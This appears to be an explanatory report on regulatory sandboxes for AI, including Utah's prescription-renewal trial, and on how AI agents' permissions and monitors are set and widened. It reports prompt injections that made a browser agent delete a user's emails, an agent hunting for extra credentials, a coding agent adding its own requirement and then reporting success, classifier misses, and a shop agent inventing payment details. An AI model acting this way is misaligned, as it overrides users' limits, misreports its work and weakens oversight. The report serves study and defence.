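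## Regulatory sandboxes: trials under relaxed rules

A robotaxi company in California can apply for a permit because the state has written rules for driverless cars. Many AI services have no such route. The law may reserve a task, such as renewing a prescription, for a licensed professional, and software can't hold a licence. A regulatory sandbox lets a company offer the service anyway, for a limited time and on the regulator's conditions. Engineers also use "sandbox" for an environment that isolates software from the rest of a computer and from real accounts, but a service in a regulatory sandbox has real customers.

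### How the British sandbox worked

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. PYMNTS's *Inside the UK's Regulatory Sandbox* credits the United Kingdom with the first, in 2016, which was run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of British financial firms. The same source cites a World Bank count of 72 more for financial technology in close to 60 jurisdictions.

To apply, a company described its product and how it planned to test it. FCA staff considered whether the product was new and could benefit consumers, and whether the company needed the sandbox and was ready to test. They received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50.

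The FCA could then give an unlicensed company a restricted authorisation to serve a limited number of customers, waive or modify one of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action if the company kept to the agreed terms. It couldn't waive an Act of Parliament. The company and the FCA also agreed on the length of the test and on protections for customers.

The company reported to the FCA during the test and submitted a final report afterwards. It also needed an exit plan so that it could stop early without stranding its customers. Finishing the test didn't automatically lift the restrictions, so a company that wanted to grow had to apply separately to have them removed.

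### Why funding is not evidence of safety

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known evaluation of the British sandbox, measured how much money its members raised. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, which allowed the researchers to separate the sandbox's effect from market trends. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

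Investors usually know less about a new product than its founders do, and they can't be sure how regulators will treat it. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* describes this as a serious obstacle for young financial firms. Admission to the sandbox may reassure investors on both points. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found evidence of positive externalities, so other firms may benefit too.

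The FCA may have picked firms that would have done well anyway. Staggered entry partly addresses this problem, because firms admitted later make a fairer comparison than firms the FCA rejected. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on funding, however, would be weak evidence about safety. Investors pay for expected profit, and a lending app might attract them by charging high fees to people who can't repay. It would then count as a success on funding, survival and perhaps patents. A safety study would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

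### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires every member country to provide at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027. Some countries had started early. Danish authorities opened a sandbox for AI and data protection in 2024, and in April 2025 Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for its own sandbox.

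A company and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. Most of the Act's requirements still apply. The company receives advice, and it is protected from administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for damage to third parties. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that the company can't adequately reduce.

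Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account". The public can read it only if the company and the authority both agree, and a company with poor results has little reason to agree. Spain's AI agency used its sandbox to write guidance on complying with the Act, which is useful to other companies but doesn't show how safely the 12 systems worked.

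Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the national authority and register the test. A test can last up to six months and may be extended by up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must report serious incidents and is liable for damage.

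The reversibility condition is a sensible limit, but it protects people only while there is time to act. A recruiter can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but not after someone else has taken the job. The approval step is weaker because the company may treat its plan as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval. An understaffed authority could therefore let a test begin without reading the plan.

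### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's sandbox goes further than the European ones because the state sets rules aside. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, contains the terms. To qualify under Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements*, a company needs a product whose potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks and an effective plan for monitoring those risks.

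A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of a pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription. The AI then asks whether the drug is working and checks for side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or refer the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026). The approved list had 191 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives.

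Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals and set aside parts of its telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal they relied on the AI to handle. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Patients can still sue, but the state has given up one means of making the named doctor check the renewal.

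Privacy law and federal law still apply, though it is less clear whether federal law permits the service. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. A regulator's decision not to intervene is a less secure basis for a trial than a waiver, because the regulator can change its mind.

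### Removing the doctor in stages

The agreement withdraws physician review in three phases. The last column applies the rule of three from accident-free driving, treating each patient as one renewal:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Rate of harmful errors still possible after a clean record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | About 1 in 83 |
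| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | About 1 in 417 |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Depends on the number sampled |

The first phase can expose common mistakes at little risk to patients, but it is too small to find rare ones. The third phase would often miss those too. Suppose the AI processes 2,000 renewals a month and makes two harmful errors. A reviewer who samples 5% of the renewals has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the errors that month. Patients, pharmacists and other doctors would have to catch the errors the reviewer misses.

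The threshold for leaving phase one has changed. Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients in total. The state later adopted the stricter version, so each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions and only with the office's approval. The drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the AI works without prior review in all of them.

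That is an improvement, since a good record with heart drugs is little evidence of how well the AI would handle antidepressants. But a group could still advance mainly on the AI's record with the easier drugs in it. Aspirin is in the same group as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner, so 250 renewals, mostly for aspirin, might count towards letting the AI renew apixaban. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

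A gate needs a pass mark as well as a number of cases. The agreement also calls for benchmarks on how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. The office's FAQ does set pass marks for newer trials in which AI diagnoses and treats a condition. Doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must never miss a condition that should have stopped it.

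### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results Utah published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

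Doctronic would therefore pass a 95% threshold on the second figure but not on the first. The first figure is the stricter test because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first doctor had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% for mistakes shared by the AI and the first doctor. Even by the second figure, about two of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that neither doctor approved.

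The doctors also relied on the information that the AI had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both doctors might agree on an unsafe renewal. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the trial.

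When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious. Excess caution is the safer kind of error, though it can leave someone without medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Doing so would weaken the existing evidence, because the earlier agreement rate for approvals doesn't cover the borderline cases that the AI would start approving instead of referring to a doctor.

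The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

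After seven months, the trial was still in phase one, and a doctor had approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The absence of serious incidents therefore reflects the work of the AI and the doctors together, much as a robotaxi's record with a specialist at the wheel reflects both the car and the specialist.

### Doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions, and that without this review patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

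The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still checking every renewal. It added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law. The physician review was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address whether the later phases would be safe.

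The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to those later phases. It argued that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't establish that an AI is safe to use independently. Doctronic answers that many clinicians already renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than ordinary practice. Both could be right, since the AI may miss problems that a careful doctor would catch and still catch some that a rushed clinic would miss.

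Only a comparison group could show which effect is larger. Utah could randomly assign eligible patients to the AI or to the usual process, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. If 1% of patients have a serious problem under the usual process and the AI doubles that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agreement includes no comparison group, and its performance measures in all three phases mostly cover agreement, convenience and satisfaction.

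Another concern is whether those judging the results are impartial. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the early data, and the office that approved the trial has a duty to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Officials replied that the state has no financial interest in the outcome, but an office can also have its reputation at stake. Outside scrutiny is a better safeguard. The state has begun an independent evaluation, published the agreement and set up a working group with the medical board. Evaluators from outside the government will also vet future proposals.

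### What a successful trial permits

Utah has kept adding trials. Legion Health's covers psychiatric refills, and August AI and Expect Fitness have approval to offer refills and pelvic-floor therapy. Nolla Health's trial goes further by letting AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI will then prescribe on its own for 500 more, and doctors will review its decisions each day, after the prescriptions are issued.

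At that scale, an AI can meet the 95% pass mark even if its long-run rate of agreement with doctors is lower. If doctors would agree with it 93% of the time, it would have a 29% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100. Nolla's AI can only choose from preapproved topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. In the newer trials, a severe adverse event must also be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then resume checking every prescription in advance. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic trigger, though the state can end it at any time.

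The rules for moving beyond a trial are less clear. A Utah agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of up to a year each. When the agreement ends, the old rule applies again. The office can recommend a permanent change, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can make one. The state has proposed four models to the medical board: AI working under a physician's oversight, something like a medical licence for AI, approval based on clinical trials, and continuous oversight of each system throughout its life. Each would require different evidence, so a company can't know whether the data it is collecting now will be enough.

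The trial also covers only one company's product. Utah chooses its participants carefully, which protects patients, but a good result for Doctronic would be poor evidence about a competitor with a different model and weaker checks. The state was asking for help with about 40 new proposals when it briefed the medical board.

Two of Utah's five refill and treatment trials had not begun by early October 2026, and Nolla's had only just started. Doctronic's appears to be the only trial with published performance figures. Those figures could support a cautious move to phase two for a group of medicines that has met its threshold, but they don't support letting AI renew prescriptions with only occasional checks, because no published result covers a period when AI worked that way.

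## How software agents' permissions are restricted and widened

Utah and Doctronic needed a signed agreement before they could plan to reduce doctors' checks on an AI, but someone using a software agent can often stop checking its work by changing one setting.

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. Because the model only produces text, the agent can access only what its tools and accounts allow. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop may have access to a great deal, and Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, list files, credentials and the production systems that customers use.

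### Which limits hold when the model is wrong

| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Keeps the agent off the user's own computer | Software |
| File and network limits | Block other folders and unapproved internet addresses | Software |
| Narrow credentials | Open one account, perhaps only for reading | The service that checks them |
| Spending cap | Refuses payments above a set total | The bank or payment software |
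| Approval prompt | Holds an action until someone accepts it | Software to hold the action, the user to judge it |
| Log | Records what the agent did | Software to keep it, a person to read it |
| Undo | Restores earlier versions of files or settings | Software, and a saved copy |
| Written instructions | Tell the agent what to avoid | The model |

How reliably a limit holds depends on where it is set. A $200 limit on the agent's payment card holds whatever the model does, while "never spend more than $200" in its instructions works only if the model follows it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with one file of written rules. Three of them passed almost as many hidden tests with the file as without it. The fourth, Codex CLI, added a requirement of its own, passed 31 percentage points fewer tests with the file than without it, and reported success. Written rules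 can therefore fail when an agent is too cautious as well as when it disobeys them.

For agents that manage servers, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes putting most of the limits in software. The agent can't connect to anything on the internet except its model, and every action passes through a gateway. An approval covers one exact action and then expires, so an agent can't reuse permission for a $20 payment to make a $2,000 one. The gateway also limits spending and the number of changes, and hands control to a person after repeated failures.

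Limiting an agent's credentials matters because agents sometimes look for more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. On an isolated machine with a single read-only credential, it would have found no others.

### An email-and-payments agent in five stages

Suppose the owner of a small business gives an agent access to her mailbox and later to a payment account. This agent is invented, but each stage gives it a power that real agents already have:

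| Stage | Worst reversible outcome | Worst irreversible outcome | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A summary omits an invoice, and she finds it later | The agent opens a hostile link that passes confidential text to a stranger | Summaries that match the mailbox; planted attacks that fail; a network test that finds no way out |
| Draft | A draft has the wrong price, and she corrects it | She sends a draft that contains another customer's details | How often she changes drafts, and how serious the mistakes were |
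| Act with approval | She approves a duplicate payment, and the supplier refunds it | She approves a payment to a fraudster | Error rate against the original invoices; share of planted errors she catches |
| Act within a cap | The agent pays known suppliers twice, up to the cap | Fraudsters collect the full cap every day until she notices | A long record that matches the bank statements; a stop button that works |
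| Act freely | The agent signs contracts that she can cancel | The agent empties the account and sends private files to strangers | No later stage, but continued monitoring and an automatic return to approval |

Even reading email is risky, because a language model receives its instructions and the content of an email as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. A supplier's message might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every email marked "confidential".

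A spending cap limits some harms much better than others. If the cap is $200 a day and the agent's owner checks her bank statement weekly, she can lose $1,400 before she notices. But the cap doesn't stop the agent from emailing out her customer list, because sending an email costs nothing. She would need a separate rule for that, such as letting the agent write only to existing contacts.

For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening permissions for one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. The owner might let the agent file newsletters without approval and pay regular suppliers up to a set limit, but still require approval for every payment to a new account.

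She would struggle to collect enough evidence for the later stages on her own. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 payments with 95% confidence, she would need about 3,000 error-free payments, which would take 300 days at ten a day. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a local record, even a clean one, can never justify wider autonomy for some actions. The developer could pool the records of many customers, but their mailboxes and suppliers differ, and one hostile email might work against all of them.

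### How closely people check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These high rates could mean that most commands are harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

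Users also change how they approve an agent's actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

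Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. However, the interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these necessarily involved danger. The people who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

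Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to measure how well people catch dangerous actions. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a change to its product. Even if people are three times as careful with their own work, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

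### What a careless reviewer adds

Suppose the email-and-payments agent proposes 1,000 payments, and ten are wrong. If the owner catches errors as often as Anthropic's testers did, she stops one or two of them. Her review lowers the chance that an approved payment is wrong from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 116. If she caught 95% of errors, that chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

Careless review also weakens the evidence for moving to the next stage. An agent that makes errors on 1% of payments has a 71% chance of completing 250 payments without a rejection from the careless owner, compared with 9% from the careful one. With the careless owner, it would take about 2,200 payments without a rejection to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, compared with 300 for a perfect reviewer.

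The owner can test whether she still notices errors by having someone plant wrong payments among the real ones. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend such checks because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the approval rate can also mislead. If the owner corrects the amount on every payment before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would have been wrong every time on its own, so the useful figure is the share of payments she approves unchanged.

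Fewer prompts should help users stay attentive. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covered almost a million tool uses by its business customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user eight times in every 1,000 actions. The share would be higher for an email agent, since nobody can unsend a message. Limiting prompts can't be the only protection, though, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

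### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier does much of the reviewing, judging actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

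In its first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

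By August 2026, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. Adding a tired human reviewer would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, because the testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught.

Data from real use suggest the same, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

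Auto mode can do much worse on ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. This result is compatible with the 89% figure because the tester study used clearly dangerous commands.

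Anthropic's standard was whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. That standard is fair for users who approve everything and for the quarter of sessions that began with prompts switched off. It is a low standard for a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps. The published measurements covered only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that handles email and payments.

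### A browser agent from 1,000 users to general release

Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but he worries more about prompt injection than about agents causing damage by accident. A browser agent is especially exposed because any page it visits could contain an attack and it can act through the user's existing logins.

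Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes one attack that worked before the company added new defences. An email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. In the pilot, users chose which websites the agent could access, and it asked before purchases and other high-risk actions. Anthropic also blocked financial sites. The number of users grew as follows:

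| Date | Who could use it | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2% (23.6% without the new safeguards) | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | 0% with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, 0.3% with Fable 5 | Stronger attacks devised by professional testers |

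The percentages don't form a single trend because the test changed each time. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks on the newer test. The 1.4% figure was therefore low largely because the attacks were weaker. Anthropic had already opened a beta to all paid plans on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, about eight months before the general release.

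Anthropic had wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not give a figure. When it gave all Max subscribers access in November, it acknowledged that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

Successful attacks can become more numerous even as their success rate falls, if the number of users grows. If every user encountered one attack a month, the pilot's 1,000 users would suffer 112 successful attacks a month at a rate of 11.2%, while a million users would suffer 3,000 at 0.3%. These rates apply to deliberate attacks, not ordinary browsing, and nobody knows how often users encounter such attacks. To control the total harm, a gate would need to limit the number of users as well as the success rate.

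Permissions widened along with the user base. By the general release, a classifier approved actions automatically unless the user chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the agent still asked before some costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases or sharing personal data. Keeping those prompts makes sense because users can more easily take them seriously when they are few and important.

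An outside test of Claude Code also found strong resistance to injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's equivalent reviewer, let through 5.83% of attempts. If all 720 attempts were independent, the Claude result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But repeating a failed attack reveals less than trying a new one, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%.

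### Admission by user group: Mythos and Fable

Claude Mythos Preview raised a different concern, that its users might attack other people's systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected partners in its Project Glasswing programme. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The restriction gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers could use a similar model.

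The programme began with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The company wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" them.

One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with new limits on what most users could do. When classifiers detect a request about hacking, or about most biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these restrictions removed.

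The evidence for the safeguards was substantial but incomplete. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company now considered the safeguards robust enough for general release, but it didn't explain what had changed since 2 June. It may have finished its work that week or judged the same evidence differently.

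On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

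The two sides had no agreed standard for deciding whether the Amazon finding justified a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A technique that reveals only what weaker models already provide would score low on the first criterion. A regulator would still have to decide what score justifies a suspension.

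### Do published autonomy levels have measurable gates?

Researchers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses five levels similar to the invented agent's: observe, propose, act after approval, act within limits, and act while delegating to other agents.

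*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every action. A level can describe an agent's permissions without showing that the agent should have them. The paper also proposes that an outside body issue certificates, which would cap an agent's level and need renewal when its tools or environment change.

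An evaluator would determine the level by giving the agent increasing amounts of help until its task score reached a threshold, T, which Feng and colleagues do not specify. Their test also measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, not how safely it works. The email-and-payments agent could complete 99% of its tasks unaided and still lose the business's savings in the remaining 1%.

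*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability, but its guidance on human oversight gives no figure for how reliable they must be. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, is more specific, though it leaves most numerical targets to the user. It requires every claim an agent makes about its work to be verified or explicitly flagged before the agent can hand that work back without step-by-step approval. An agent automatically loses a level of autonomy if its results deteriorate, for instance after a model upgrade.

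Weber and Taneja's formula for promotion requires a person to authorise the step. The agent's correction rate must also be below a set maximum and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If a reliable quality score is available, enough of the agent's outputs must pass it too. These conditions are measurable, but the user must choose the maximum correction rate and the quality thresholds. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers but did not test whether the formula prevented harm.

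Taken literally, the formula also prevents an agent with no corrections in either period from ever advancing, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Requiring only that the rate not rise would fix this, but an agent whose other scores passed would then advance even if its reviewer approved everything. The gate should therefore also require the reviewer to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

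## What software agents have done outside their test environments

A business owner can limit what her own agent may do, but she cannot control the agents it deals with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it and people outside it can affect each other.

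In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's assistants both want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way can later spend this currency on something its own user cares about more. The bargaining involves only software, but somebody still has to pay the hotel in ordinary money for a real room. The researchers therefore argue that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless.

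In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse faster than people could react. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash among agents could spread to the wider economy if the agent economy is permeable, meaning open to the human one. They also point out that no single company decides how permeable an agent economy is, because that depends on everyone's choices. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to appear by accident unless governments and companies coordinate.

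### How to keep an agent economy partly separate

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes safeguards that mostly have to be in place before trading starts, because a person can't review thousands of decisions made in an instant. Agents for high-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a sealed environment. Regulators could partly isolate sections of agent markets so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest, and agents could carry credentials that others can verify. Tomašev and colleagues also consider auctions that distribute resources fairly, since early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

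The agent-only currency is the most concrete of these ideas. People would oversee its exchange for ordinary money, so they could stop a crisis there. Suppose the exchange pays out at most $50,000 a day. If prices in the agents' economy collapse and every agent tries to cash out at once, people have a day to close the exchange before more than $50,000 can leave. But controlling the exchange doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file or writing to a stranger, and the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved data, code and messages.

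### A shop run by an agent

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind a simulated shopkeeping test called Vending-Bench, ran a trial with real goods and small stakes. They put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. They told Claudius to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the company's messaging system, while people stocked the shelves.

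The first phase lost money. The Decoder reported that Claudius turned down $100 for a product worth $15, sold goods below cost, invented payment details and let customers talk it into discounts. But it consistently refused requests for illegal or sensitive products, which suggests that an agent can be good at refusing dangerous requests and still be easy to exploit.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes. A person still had to approve purchases. The business now rarely lost money in a given week, and Anthropic opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

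Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it offered little protection against the mistakes they shared. A third agent, which only designed merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

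The better results are hard to interpret because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and staffing during the same period. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for bargains, which may account for some of the improvement. Anthropic expanded the business abroad before it had proved reliable, and joked that a business unable to profit reliably from its most popular items might not be ready to expand.

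New customers soon found the agent's weaknesses again. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases, and the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Months of trading with Anthropic staff had been weak evidence of how the agent would handle strangers trying to exploit it.

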